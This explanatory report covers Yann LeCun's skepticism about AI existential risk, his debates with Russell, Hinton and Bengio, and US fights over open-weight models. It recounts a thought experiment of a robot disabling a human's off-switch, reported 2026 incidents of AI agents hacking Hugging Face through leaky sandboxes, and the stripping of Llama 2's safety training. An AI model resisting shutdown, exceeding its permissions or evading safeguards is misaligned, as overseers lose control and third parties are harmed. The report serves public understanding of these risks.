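# Yann LeCun's influence on the public debate over AI risk

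## How LeCun became the best-known skeptic of AI catastrophe

Yann LeCun, born near Paris in 1960, is a French-American computer scientist and one of the founders of modern artificial intelligence. At Bell Labs, starting in 1988, he led the development of convolutional neural networks, programs that pass small filters across an image and learn from examples which patterns matter. The company NCR used a version to read bank checks. LeCun joined Facebook, now Meta, in December 2013 to run its AI research laboratory, and later became chief AI scientist. In March 2019 he, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks and is the basis of almost all current AI. The press calls the three laureates the "godfathers of AI". LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and now chairs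 AMI Labs, a start-up trying to develop a successor to large language models, the text-predicting systems behind ChatGPT and Claude.

Hinton and Bengio both warn of existential risk from AI, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of human control. LeCun rejects that warning. He also champions open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. People often call these models "open source", though that term strictly also requires open code and information about the training data. People can use a closed model only through its owner's website, app or programming interface. LeCun's two positions support each other, since developers have less reason to restrict access to an AI that cannot run out of control.

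LeCun's statements are easier to establish than their effect on anyone's views. Evidence of his influence falls into three grades. The strongest is a direct role, where LeCun took part in the decision himself. The next is named credit, where a politician, executive or writer cites him as a source. The weakest is parallel argument, where someone says the same thing but there is no evidence that it came from him.

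### The case in four steps

LeCun argues that language models are far from human intelligence because they lack a reliable grasp of cause and effect in the physical world. In Seoul in October 2026, he noted that AI proves theorems and passes professional exams, while robots struggle with chores that a 10-year-old can do without training (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*). The obvious reply is that a system doesn't need to be able to do chores to do great damage through computers.

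In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that an intelligent machine would not want to rule, because the urge to dominate comes from natural selection, which AI never went through. Critics answer that AI could seek power without that urge, because staying switched on and gaining power would help it achieve almost any goal.

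He also holds that progress comes gradually, field by field, so engineers can make AI safe much as they made jets safe. In Seoul, he said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). But engineers learned much of what they know about aviation safety from crashes, and people who had permanently lost control of an AI would have no chance to apply what they learned.

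LeCun does take seriously the danger that a few companies will control AI. In an interview at Davos in January 2026, he complained that corporate secrecy is stifling open research, according to Stellar Moments' summary, *Yann LeCun* (2026). However, spreading the technology widely also gives it to careless and malicious people, and nobody can recall a model once others have copied it.

### From the coffee robot to "complete B.S."

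Well before he won the Turing Award, LeCun was saying that robots would lack human drives. The award gave his opinion more weight, and six months later, on 26 September 2019, Scientific American published his article with Zador. They used animals as evidence. Orangutans are intelligent and mostly solitary, and the females do not seek dominance; among elephants, the males fight for it. LeCun and Zador concluded that dominance is more closely linked to testosterone than to intelligence. They acknowledged other dangers, writing that AI "almost certainly will" become a weapon and may deepen inequality.

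When LeCun shared the article online, Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, replied with a thought experiment, recorded in the transcript *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation. Russell imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee, a human who might switch it off, and a button that disables the human. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of a switch-off is *p*, the robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* when it leaves the human alone and 1 when it presses the button first. Pressing the button therefore gives the higher expected reward however small *p* is, even if the robot has no hatred or survival instinct.

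LeCun gave five replies. He argued that the robot's interest in self-preservation ends once it has delivered the coffee, and that only an "unbelievably stupid" designer would give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. He said designers would keep a way to add new terms to the objective when something went wrong. He also argued that any machine has a body that people can attack, and that a second machine, built solely to stop the first, would win if it had similar computing power. Zador objected to the setup instead, arguing that harming people invites retaliation, so pressing the button also puts the coffee at risk. If that risk is *r*, the robot presses the button only when *r* is smaller than *p*.

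LeCun did not refute Russell's mathematics or claim to. He objected that competent people would never build such a robot. "Why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" he asked. As evidence that people correct bad objectives, he pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell replied that the example illustrated his fear, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. Richard Mallah, another participant, added that people can make money from AI before it is safe.

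Bengio, the moderator, thought the others disagreed about how much risk to accept. In his view, LeCun and Zador might settle for a 99.9% chance of getting a machine's values right, while Russell would not, because human survival was at stake. Bengio also worried that one person, out of foolishness or greed, might release a dangerous system. LeCun thought the discussion was premature. He wrote that they were "arguing about the sex of angels" as long as no one had even the beginnings of a design for autonomous AI of non-trivial intelligence.

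The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 moved the subject from such threads into the news. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. Bengio and Russell signed it, but LeCun refused. Yao (2023) put his disagreement directly under the headline of *Musk, Wozniak Support Pausing the Training of ‘Powerful’ AI*. On 7 April LeCun and Andrew Ng, founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, held a broadcast titled *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea* (2023). VentureBeat reported that it drew thousands of viewers. LeCun called the proposed delay "a new wave of obscurantism". He said governments should regulate products that reach the public and leave research alone, because research is how products become safer. He also said that few people really believed in an AI that wipes out humanity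 at short notice.

That last remark looked wrong within two months, when Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of others signed the Statement on AI Risk, which ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun's language grew sharper as the alarm spread. In June 2023 he called the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", a remark that *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) contrasted with the fears of business leaders. In October 2024, when the Wall Street Journal asked him whether AI would soon be smart enough to threaten humanity, he answered, "complete B.S."

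### Why reporters call him

Very few people have the standing to give a journalist who has quoted Hinton on extinction a second opinion of equal weight. Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026) gave LeCun's standing as the reason to listen to him, saying that few people in the industry can credibly tell its most powerful executives to be quiet. Until late 2025 he also held a senior post at Meta, so he could speak as an insider at one of the companies building the technology.

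LeCun's blunt public statements on X and Threads helped make him well known because they are easy to quote in headlines. On Threads, while still at Meta, he called Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, a "doomer", his dismissive label for people who think AI catastrophe is likely. Because Amodei kept building the technology anyway, LeCun argued, he must be either "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt" or have a "huge superiority complex", as The Decoder reported. In 2026 he took the same tone on employment. In April he said Amodei "knows absolutely nothing" about how technological revolutions affect work, according to Business Today's *‘Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...’* (2026). In May, Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) quoted him calling the idea that AI will erase 20% of jobs "ridiculously stupid". Angelo's *An AI ‘godfather’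 says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’* (2026) covered the same interview the next day.

Other well-known skeptics offer reporters something different from LeCun. Ng agreed with him about the pause and was, if anything, more relaxed. In their broadcast, Ng thought it implausible for decades, maybe centuries, that an AI could outwit all of humanity, whereas LeCun had no doubt that machines would equal or surpass people in every domain within the next few decades. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who argued on LeCun's side in the Munk Debate of June 2023, considers talk of extinction groundless speculation. She has no company backing her and a smaller public following than LeCun. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus shares LeCun's low opinion of language models but signed the pause letter. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going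 to kill all humans*, rejects extinction by 2030 but insists that AI is already doing harm and carries many real risks. An editor who wants a plain "no" to set against Hinton's "yes" can therefore get one from LeCun, while Marcus is an awkward choice.

Fortune, Axios and Capacity have all used the word "godfather" in headlines about LeCun, which gives him the same standing as Hinton before the reader reaches any argument. These headlines show how editors present him, but finding out whether he is also the most-cited skeptic would require a count of news stories.

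LeCun told Axios, in a remark Capacity repeated, that chief executives "have a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell," but he has interests of his own too. While he worked at Meta, the company gave away open-weight models and stood to lose from rules against them. In March 2026 his company AMI Labs announced that it had raised $1.03 billion, on the premise that language models will not reach human-level intelligence. These interests are a reason to treat his claims with the same caution he urges toward the executives' claims, though they do not make him wrong.

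### The rogue agents of 2026

By autumn 2026 LeCun's opponents included the heads of the leading laboratories. In September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote in a widely shared post that staff there sincerely believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Why AI needs more time* (McKinney and Haggard, 2026) reports that on 12 September the leaders of the most powerful American AI firms asked the government to regulate them and to slow development. In 2023 the call for a pause had come largely from outside those firms.

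In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked LeCun about this and similar incidents in an interview that Fortune published on 1 October. LeCun said that he had "zero concerns" and that the incidents were "totally preventable". He said the agents had done what people asked of them, and he blamed the sandboxes, the sealed computing environments meant to hold them, which he called "leaky and horribly designed". He directed his anger at effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much work on AI risk, which he called "super toxic", and at Amodei, whom he called "completely deluded". Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, reported the insults in another outlet the next day.

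Others agreed with him about the cause. In September, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had already called the Hugging Face hack the "responsibility of OpenAI management". Forlini noted the resemblance but did not suggest that Bessent got the idea from LeCun. An OpenAI safety researcher had likewise complained that the laboratories understand too little about cybersecurity. But while LeCun had zero concern, the researcher counted this problem among the main reasons why AI may cause "great harm to the world".

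The insider has the stronger argument on this point. In 2019 LeCun's reassurance rested on his confidence that competent designers would build in safeguards. In 2026, by his own account, some of the best-funded designers in the world had built bad ones. And if the agents were only doing what people had asked, they resembled Russell's coffee robot, which also does harm while running an ordinary errand, without any wish to dominate. The hack doesn't refute LeCun's other claim, that better engineering could have prevented it, and it came nowhere near causing human extinction.

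On 12 October, in Seoul, LeCun went into more detail, saying that AI taking over the world is science fiction and that today's systems are not clever enough to control humanity. Reports differ on how much he conceded. 박 reports him saying that developers can fine-tune language models, that is, train them further, so that they withhold dangerous answers. In 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), he admits that users can get round the safeguards with crafted prompts and that fine-tuning alone can hardly constrain a model completely. The two statements are compatible, but only the second explains why he wants a different kind of machine.

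That machine would contain a world model, a component that predicts what happens next from the present state of the world and a possible action. The system could then try out a plan internally and check it against safety constraints before acting. In *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026), LeCun asked how anyone can make sure that a system will act safely without the ability to predict consequences. He granted that building such constraints is not simple, but insisted that it is an engineering task. Russell's 2019 objection also applies here, because the check is only as good as the constraints, and Russell saw no hope of writing down the right values in advance.

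### His record as a forecaster

LeCun's confidence that AI won't cause human extinction rests partly on his predictions about the technology, which have had mixed results. In January 2022, on Lex Fridman's podcast, he said that a model trained on text alone, however powerful, would never learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. GPT-4, released fourteen months later, handled such questions easily. He has since revised his view of what AI can't do. In Seoul he said that current AI mostly replays knowledge people have already gathered, but he made an exception for mathematics and software. That exception is large, because software is what an AI agent uses to break into a company's systems.

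He has been more consistent about AI's limits in the physical world. In the 2023 broadcast he offered two tests of human-like intelligence: a robot that can clear a dinner table and a car that learns to drive as quickly as a teenager does. In October 2026 he was still using much the same tests and said machines still failed them.

His broadest prediction is that language models are a "dead end", a phrase from the headline of a New York Times interview that NYU (2026) summarized in January. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he repeated the point in July when he explained why he had left Meta. He may yet be right if the prediction means that these models will never run a household robot, but it has failed if it means that they would soon stop improving at intellectual work.

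At Davos in January 2026, LeCun called agents built on language models "a recipe for disaster". His prediction came true within six months, with the Hugging Face hack. He deserves credit for it, though the warning seems at odds with his claim to have "zero concerns".

LeCun now discusses jobs with a different emphasis. The 2019 article he put his name to cited a prediction that AI could displace 47% of American jobs in the long run, and listed this among the dangers more worrying than a robot takeover. The article also predicted that new jobs would appear, as LeCun does now, but he now calls even a figure of 20% ridiculous.

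## The press account of three laureates divided

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the Statement on AI Risk, the one-sentence warning that Hinton and Bengio signed and LeCun did not. More than 100 professors of AI also signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The list of signatories gave reporters an easy way to sort people, including the three laureates.

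The first headlines were mostly about executives. The New York Times reported that "industry leaders" were warning of extinction, and the Washington Post called them "tech leaders". The laureates appeared further down in the stories. The Times noted that two of the three Turing Award winners had signed and that LeCun had not. The BBC introduced all three as "godfathers of AI" and contrasted LeCun's dismissal of such warnings with the other two's signatures. In June The Hub (2023), a Canadian news site, asked LeCun what would make him as concerned as his "fellow Turing Award winner", Hinton. By October 2026, Fortune could announce in a headline that an AI "godfather" had "zero concerns" about human extinction without naming the other two.

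### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023 two of the laureates debated each other at the Munk Debates, a Toronto series, on the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio argued for it with Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter. LeCun and Mitchell argued against it.

All four had set out their arguments to The Hub beforehand. Bengio's main fear was that very powerful AI would be easy to obtain, and that someone, out of malice or misunderstanding, would give it instructions that lead to catastrophe. Tegmark described three routes to extinction: an AI that relentlessly pursues the wrong goal, a person who orders an AI to kill, and competition in which companies, armies and governments that keep humans in charge lose to those that don't. Mitchell replied that current systems have no desires,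 and that society has many layers of protection against a sudden shock. She found only misuse by bad actors plausible, and she didn't think it could wipe out humanity.

LeCun called safety "just another engineering problem". He said that asking for safe human-level AI now was like asking for safe turbojets in 1930, because nobody had invented the technology yet. If people couldn't build it safely, he said, they wouldn't build it, just as they had dropped the nuclear-powered cars and rockets of the 1950s. He said malicious users would face more numerous, better-funded opponents with stronger AI.

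He also conceded to The Hub that systems like ChatGPT are "intrinsically unsafe" and would remain so if scaling them up produced human-level intelligence. He didn't expect that to happen, and bet that such models would disappear within five years as more controllable designs replaced them. His reassurance therefore depends partly on a forecast that companies will stop using these models. The bet runs until June 2028, and in late 2026 language models still power ChatGPT and Claude.

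Before the debate 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. At the end the voting system failed, so the organizers collected votes by email, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* ("x-risk" means existential risk) by von Wendt (2023), who admits to siding with Bengio. A provisional count gave 61% to 39%, and the final one 64% to 36%. The results page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), records a 3-point swing and a win for LeCun's team. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, a blog post from the following week, put the gain at 4 points. Rounding can explain the difference, since two percentages that are 3 points apart after rounding could have been anywhere from 2 to 4 points apart before it.

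LeCun and Mitchell won under the rules, which reward the side that gains votes. Bengio and Tegmark could answer that almost two-thirds of the audience still agreed with them, and The Hub's headline, which Munk Debates (2023) reposted, led with that majority. The accompanying summary said that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but the vote shows only the net change. Ten percent could have moved toward LeCun while 7% moved the other way.

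The result could also have come out at 64% to 36% without anyone changing their mind, if 57% of LeCun's supporters answered the email and only 50% of Bengio's did. Even if the swing was real, LeCun and Mitchell argued as a team, so it can't be credited to him alone. Von Wendt speculates that Mitchell's flat dismissals made LeCun look like the moderate on the stage.

### Where the three differ

LeCun was closer to Bengio than to his debate partner, Mitchell, on what machines will be able to do. LeCun and Bengio both expected machines to become smarter than people, though LeCun thought essential components were still missing. Mitchell did not expect this in the near future. LeCun told The Hub that Hinton had recently cut his estimate of how long it would take from 50 or 100 years to perhaps 20.

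The three laureates disagree about whether such machines could end humanity, and the figures in circulation are unreliable. According to von Wendt, LeCun likened the danger during the debate to that of an asteroid, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, names LeCun as an expert who thinks the probability of catastrophe is effectively zero, but the title Field gives for LeCun's post has the figure as less than 1%, a limit a million times higher than Tegmark's number. Von Wendt first reported that Bengio put the existential risk at 10% to 50%, but Bengio wrote in to say that the range was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands at a workshop.

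The laureates divide differently on slowing development. Bengio signed the pause letter of March 2023, but Hinton, who was still employed at Google, and LeCun did not.

LeCun wants the most capable models to be available to everyone, while Hinton opposes releasing the weights of the largest ones. Bengio's position in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, an essay of July 2024, is more qualified than the two-against-one account suggests. He grants that open release may currently help safety more than it hurts, because academics can study the models. His objection is that a future release could be dangerous, and nobody could repair a flaw in copies already downloaded. He wants elected governments, rather than chief executives, to decide when a model is too dangerous to release.

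In the same essay, Bengio writes that the three most-cited experts in AI are now worried, a group that can't include LeCun. The split among the "godfathers" therefore depends on choosing three eminent researchers by the 2018 prize rather than by citations.

### Hinton's and Bengio's replies

Hinton replied in a post on X that LeCun, by calling the risk of an AI takeover minuscule, was giving great weight to his own opinion and almost none to those of many equally qualified experts. If LeCun thinks there is a one in ten chance that his colleagues are right, and they put the risk at 10%, his own estimate should be at least 1%. To stay at one in 100 million, he would have to give them about a one in ten million chance of being right. Hinton's objection therefore weakens the asteroid comparison but barely affects the milder claim of "less than 1%".

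Bengio's essay mentions LeCun once, as a friend he has often debated. The arguments it answers include several that LeCun makes, but it attributes none of them to him. LeCun expects developers to build in safeguards. To show how safeguards could fail, Bengio imagines an AI with a main goal, G, and a safety specification, S, written in ordinary language. If the AI can easily achieve G while respecting every interpretation of S, there is no problem. If it can't, it has to search for a way to satisfy both, and a powerful search is likely to find a reading of S that obeys its letter but defeats its purpose, as corporate lawyers do with statutes. Legislators close such loopholes after companies find them, but Bengio doubts that people would get many chances to fix S against an AI smarter than the best legal team.

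In his interview with The Hub, LeCun answered that engineers would start with systems much less intelligent than people, keep them in a sandbox where they could switch them off, and make them smarter gradually. This works if engineers can learn what they need to know about strong systems from the failures of weak ones, which Bengio doubts. It also requires good sandboxes, which, by LeCun's own account, OpenAI lacked in 2026.

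Bengio also rejects the idea that good people's AIs will defeat bad people's. He argues that having more AIs on the good side doesn't help when attack is easier than defense. A rogue AI could develop a biological weapon in secret and release it everywhere at once, while the defenders were still looking for a cure. Human armies hesitate to use such weapons because the disease may infect their own side, but it couldn't infect an AI.

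He disagrees with people who, like LeCun, take comfort from clumsy robots. He argues that an AI needn't match every human ability, and that matching the best AI researchers would be enough. Companies could run hundreds of thousands of copies, which could then speed up work on robotics.

The underlying disagreement is about who has to prove what. Bengio wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about. LeCun can fairly say that nobody can provide such evidence for a machine that nobody has designed. But Bengio wants to start early because laws and treaties take years or decades and the machine might arrive sooner, and that reason doesn't depend on knowing the design.

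### What other researchers believe

LeCun can appeal to his colleagues' views just as Hinton can. In October 2023, he wrote on X that very few academic colleagues believe the doomsday scenarios. In the same exchange, he accused Hinton and Bengio of helping those who lobby against open AI.

That same month, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median answer, which Bengio cites, was 5%. LeCun was right if "believe" means "expect", because most respondents thought catastrophe unlikely, but he was wrong about a very large minority if it means "consider a serious possibility".

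Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported objections to the survey's framing and funding links. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object that asking for a probability treats researchers as forecasters and hides how unsure they are. In June and July 2024, they instead emailed 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers and asked an open question about what one thing worried them most about AI. They got 4,260 usable responses. Only 3.4% of the answers concerned existential risk, and another 4.0% concerned keeping AI aligned with human values and under control. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%.

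In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, a member of the same team, answers the title question with "Our survey suggests not". That overstates the result, because the team asked only for each person's greatest worry, and someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction may still worry more about fake news. The survey does support another claim LeCun made in the same exchange, that his colleagues favor open AI. Most respondents wanted advanced models to be open source, though the team did not define the term.

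Field's survey, which places LeCun at the near-zero end of expert estimates of AI risk, examined why experts disagree. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 answered. About ten were safety researchers, recruited largely through the fellowship that supported the study. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% also thought those risks were generally overstated. Respondents fell into two clusters, one viewing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an agent that might escape control. LeCun fits neither very well, because he expects machines to have objectives and superhuman intelligence but remain obedient.

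Field suggests that much skepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and those who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was weak, at −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Unfamiliarity also can't explain LeCun's skepticism, since he argued about instrumental convergence at length with Russell in 2019. Field also had participants read a short text, usually a warning about AI or technology, and their opinions barely changed. The Munk audience's opinions also barely changed, although its members had said they were open to changing their minds.

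The press account of two laureates against one overstates the division among researchers. It contrasts people who fear extinction with a man who all but rules it out, while most of those surveyed seem to fall somewhere in between, giving catastrophe a small but real chance and worrying more about other things. The account also makes LeCun look more isolated than he is. He stands apart in how close to zero he puts the danger, but many researchers hold something close to his view of current methods. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a poll of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76% thought that scaling up those methods was unlikely to produce human-level AI.

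All these answers predate the rogue agents of 2026, and opinion may have shifted since. Grace's organization, AI Impacts, ran another round in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. In November 2026, Kauk's *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* still used the 2023 figures as the benchmark for human experts.

### LeCun's effect on the coverage

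O'Donovan and colleagues write that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate and that it favors extremes, but they surveyed researchers and didn't count news stories. Measuring LeCun's effect on coverage would require coding a large sample of articles for who appears, who is quoted last, and whether stories that quote him present extinction as more doubtful than stories that don't. Without such a count, we can only infer his effect from examples like those above. Reporters could have quoted other skeptics in 2023, but they couldn't have written about a split among the three laureates without LeCun.

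## LeCun in the American disputes over open-weight models

From 2023 to 2026, American officials repeatedly considered whether to restrict open-weight models. LeCun opposed restrictions throughout, first as a Meta executive and then independently.

### The Senate hearing of September 2023

On 19 September 2023 LeCun testified before the Senate Intelligence Committee. Its chairman, Mark Warner, opened by saying that published model weights help foreign governments just as they help start-ups and hobbyists.

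LeCun (2023), in *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, argued that open models let outsiders find and fix flaws, and give small businesses tools they couldn't build themselves. He expected an open model to become an industry standard, as open software had on the internet, and wanted that model to be American. But he took a more moderate position than his posts on X might suggest, conceding that not every model can or should be open. He also asked governments to agree on common standards, including for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

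LeCun met skepticism at the hearing transcribed in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Warner said that talk of "democratizing" access reminded him of the early social media companies, which had put off the question of guardrails. Martin Heinrich asked whether any developer's safety team could know if releasing a model was wise. LeCun answered that Meta had given its first Llama model only to researchers it had vetted. Before Meta released Llama 2, he said, testers spent thousands of hours trying to make it produce dangerous content, and the company later offered rewards to people who reported weaknesses. He added that open language models had existed for three years and the harm "has not materialized so far". He did not mention that the first Llama had leaked online about a week after its release, which defeated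 the vetting.

When James Lankford asked about China, LeCun said that Meta did not operate there. Lankford pointed out that the Chinese company Alibaba was a partner, and LeCun replied that Alibaba offered Llama 2 on its cloud service outside China, and that he didn't know more. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who testified beside him, agreed that openness helps basic technology spread but doubted that it suited specific, powerful models. Ding preferred OpenAI's arrangement, in which users access the model through the company's interface and the company can refuse them access, as it did with developers in China.

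Jon Ossoff asked LeCun what he was proposing. LeCun said that openness should "certainly not be mandated" but also not "regulated out of existence", which leaves the choice to developers. Warner then asked whether the public should trust companies alone to test their models. LeCun said that regulation exists for products on the market, such as driving assistance and medical image analysis. Warner still took him to mean that companies should decide. The hearing led to no law.

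### Weights that nobody can recall

The safety objection to open weights is that a company cannot control the copies of a model once it publishes the weights. With a closed model, it can watch for misuse, ban an account or withdraw the model. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, raised this objection in a remark quoted in a Wall Street Journal op-ed, warning that "bad actors can potentially repurpose" an open model.

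Users can also remove a model's safeguards by training it further. In October 2023, researchers connected with the safety group Palisade Research reported that they had removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200. A month earlier, LeCun had assured Heinrich that Meta had used the same kind of training to fix whatever problems its testers found.

LeCun repeated to the senators his argument that good people's AI will defeat bad people's. As evidence, he said AI had made social networks much better at taking down terrorist propaganda. But Meta can take down a post because it runs the platform, and a developer gives up that kind of control when it publishes weights.

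A better reply is that closed models fail too. Warner himself noted that users had needed very little effort to get past ChatGPT's protections, and he saw this as a reason for openness, since more people can test an open model. Their testing improves the next version, though it can't repair copies of the old one. LeCun was justified in saying in 2023 that open models had caused little harm, but those models were far weaker than the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026.

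### The charge of regulatory capture

On 29 October 2023, the day before President Biden signed an executive order on AI, LeCun accused Hassabis, Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". By this he meant that they wanted rules that would burden their competitors. In the post on X, as quoted by DailyAI, he warned that if such rules killed open AI, a few companies on the US West Coast and in China would control what everyone reads and sees. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* quotes him saying that this "keeps me up at night".

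LeCun had some grounds for suspicion. In May 2023 Altman had asked Congress for an agency to license powerful models, and Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, also favored licensing. A license would take up a larger share of a start-up's budget than of Microsoft's. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that the same three executives had converged on regulation. It noted that their companies had the lawyers and security teams to get through a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would struggle.

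The charge does not fit Hinton and Bengio well. Hinton had left Google that spring to speak freely about the danger, and Bengio was a university professor. LeCun allowed for this by accusing them only of "giving ammunition" to the lobbyists. Even where the charge is true, it is about motives, and a rule that suits a large company may still be necessary.

Biden's order required developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans and safety tests to the government. LeCun signed a letter of protest that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz sent to Biden in early November. The heads of Replit, Mistral and Shopify were among the other signatories, according to the Press Herald. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, argued that reporting to the government would make new technology harder and more expensive to develop, and could hurt open source.

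The letter also falsely claimed that recent advances had "resolved" the problem that nobody can see how AI models reach their conclusions. Casado and another signatory, the programmer John Carmack, later admitted that this was wrong, and Carmack said he hadn't proofread the letter. LeCun, a leading expert on neural networks, had signed it too. That same week he signed Mozilla's more careful *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which acknowledged that open models carry risks. Ministers from France and Taiwan also signed the Mozilla statement.

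President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. His administration said the order had hindered innovation.

### The Commerce Department's report

The order also required the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, to consult the public about open weights. Creative Commons' *CC Joins Civil Society Letter Urging U.S. to Support Openness* (2024) describes one response, a letter from a coalition of civil-society groups and academics. The letter, Open Source Initiative's *Civil Society Letter on Openness for NTIA Process* (2024), cites a report that the Commerce Department was considering a "blockade" on a broad class of AI programs.

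In July 2024 the NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights at that time. It had considered how much danger open weights add to what people can already do with closed models and other technology. It advised the government to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act, and did not rule out later restrictions. The immediate result was what LeCun wanted, but the agency's reasoning was more cautious than his because it expected that its answer might change as models improved.

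### California's SB 1047

The hardest fight was over SB 1047, a bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in February 2024. In its final form, the bill covered a model only if training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. The developer would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. If harm followed, the state's attorney general could have sued.

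The bill made some allowance for open weights by applying the duty to shut a model down only to copies under the developer's control. But the developer remained responsible for modified copies unless someone else had spent more than $10 million retraining them. This was the main open-source objection, since a developer can't know what strangers will do with its model. The immediate effect would have been small, however, because Meta's largest open model in 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, well under half the bill's threshold.

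LeCun said the bill would damage research and rested on an illusion of existential risk. He and Ng wanted governments to regulate applications instead, as LeCun had in 2023. Fortune (2024) reports that opponents also found the bill vaguely worded and feared it would strengthen the largest companies and help China. Wiener called it a "light touch, basic safety bill".

The three laureates split again over the bill. In August, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called it the "bare minimum" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* and pointed out that it created no licenses and did not require anyone to get permission to train a model. The letter addressed the fear of a licensing system but not the complaint about modified copies. In September, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the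 bill. After Hinton endorsed their letter, LeCun replied that many supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do, according to VentureBeat. He attributed this to inexperience and to "wild overestimates of their employer's lead", an explanation that doesn't fit Hinton, though it might fit a young engineer at OpenAI.

The year before, LeCun had accused several companies, including OpenAI and Google, of seeking regulation to protect themselves, but both opposed the bill. Anthropic said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

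Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Like LeCun, he objected that the bill applied strict standards even to basic functions, regardless of whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting. His other main reason, by contrast, was an argument for regulating more models. He warned that a rule for only the largest models could give the public false security, because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He did not mention LeCun in his veto message or base the veto on the fate of open models.

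Newsom then sought advice on next steps from a group that included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor whom Time lists with LeCun among the bill's opponents. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans.

### The Action Plan and the cyberattack

In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which told the government to create a "supportive environment" for open models. The plan's reasons were that start-ups can use such models without depending on one supplier, businesses can keep sensitive data to themselves, and academics need the weights for research. It also said that open models could become global standards and should therefore be American and reflect American values.

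LeCun had made nearly all of these points to the Senate two years earlier. The plan left the decision to release a model to its developer, as he had proposed to Ossoff. But by then the same arguments were common among investors and software companies, and the plan doesn't credit him, so this report grades it as a parallel argument.

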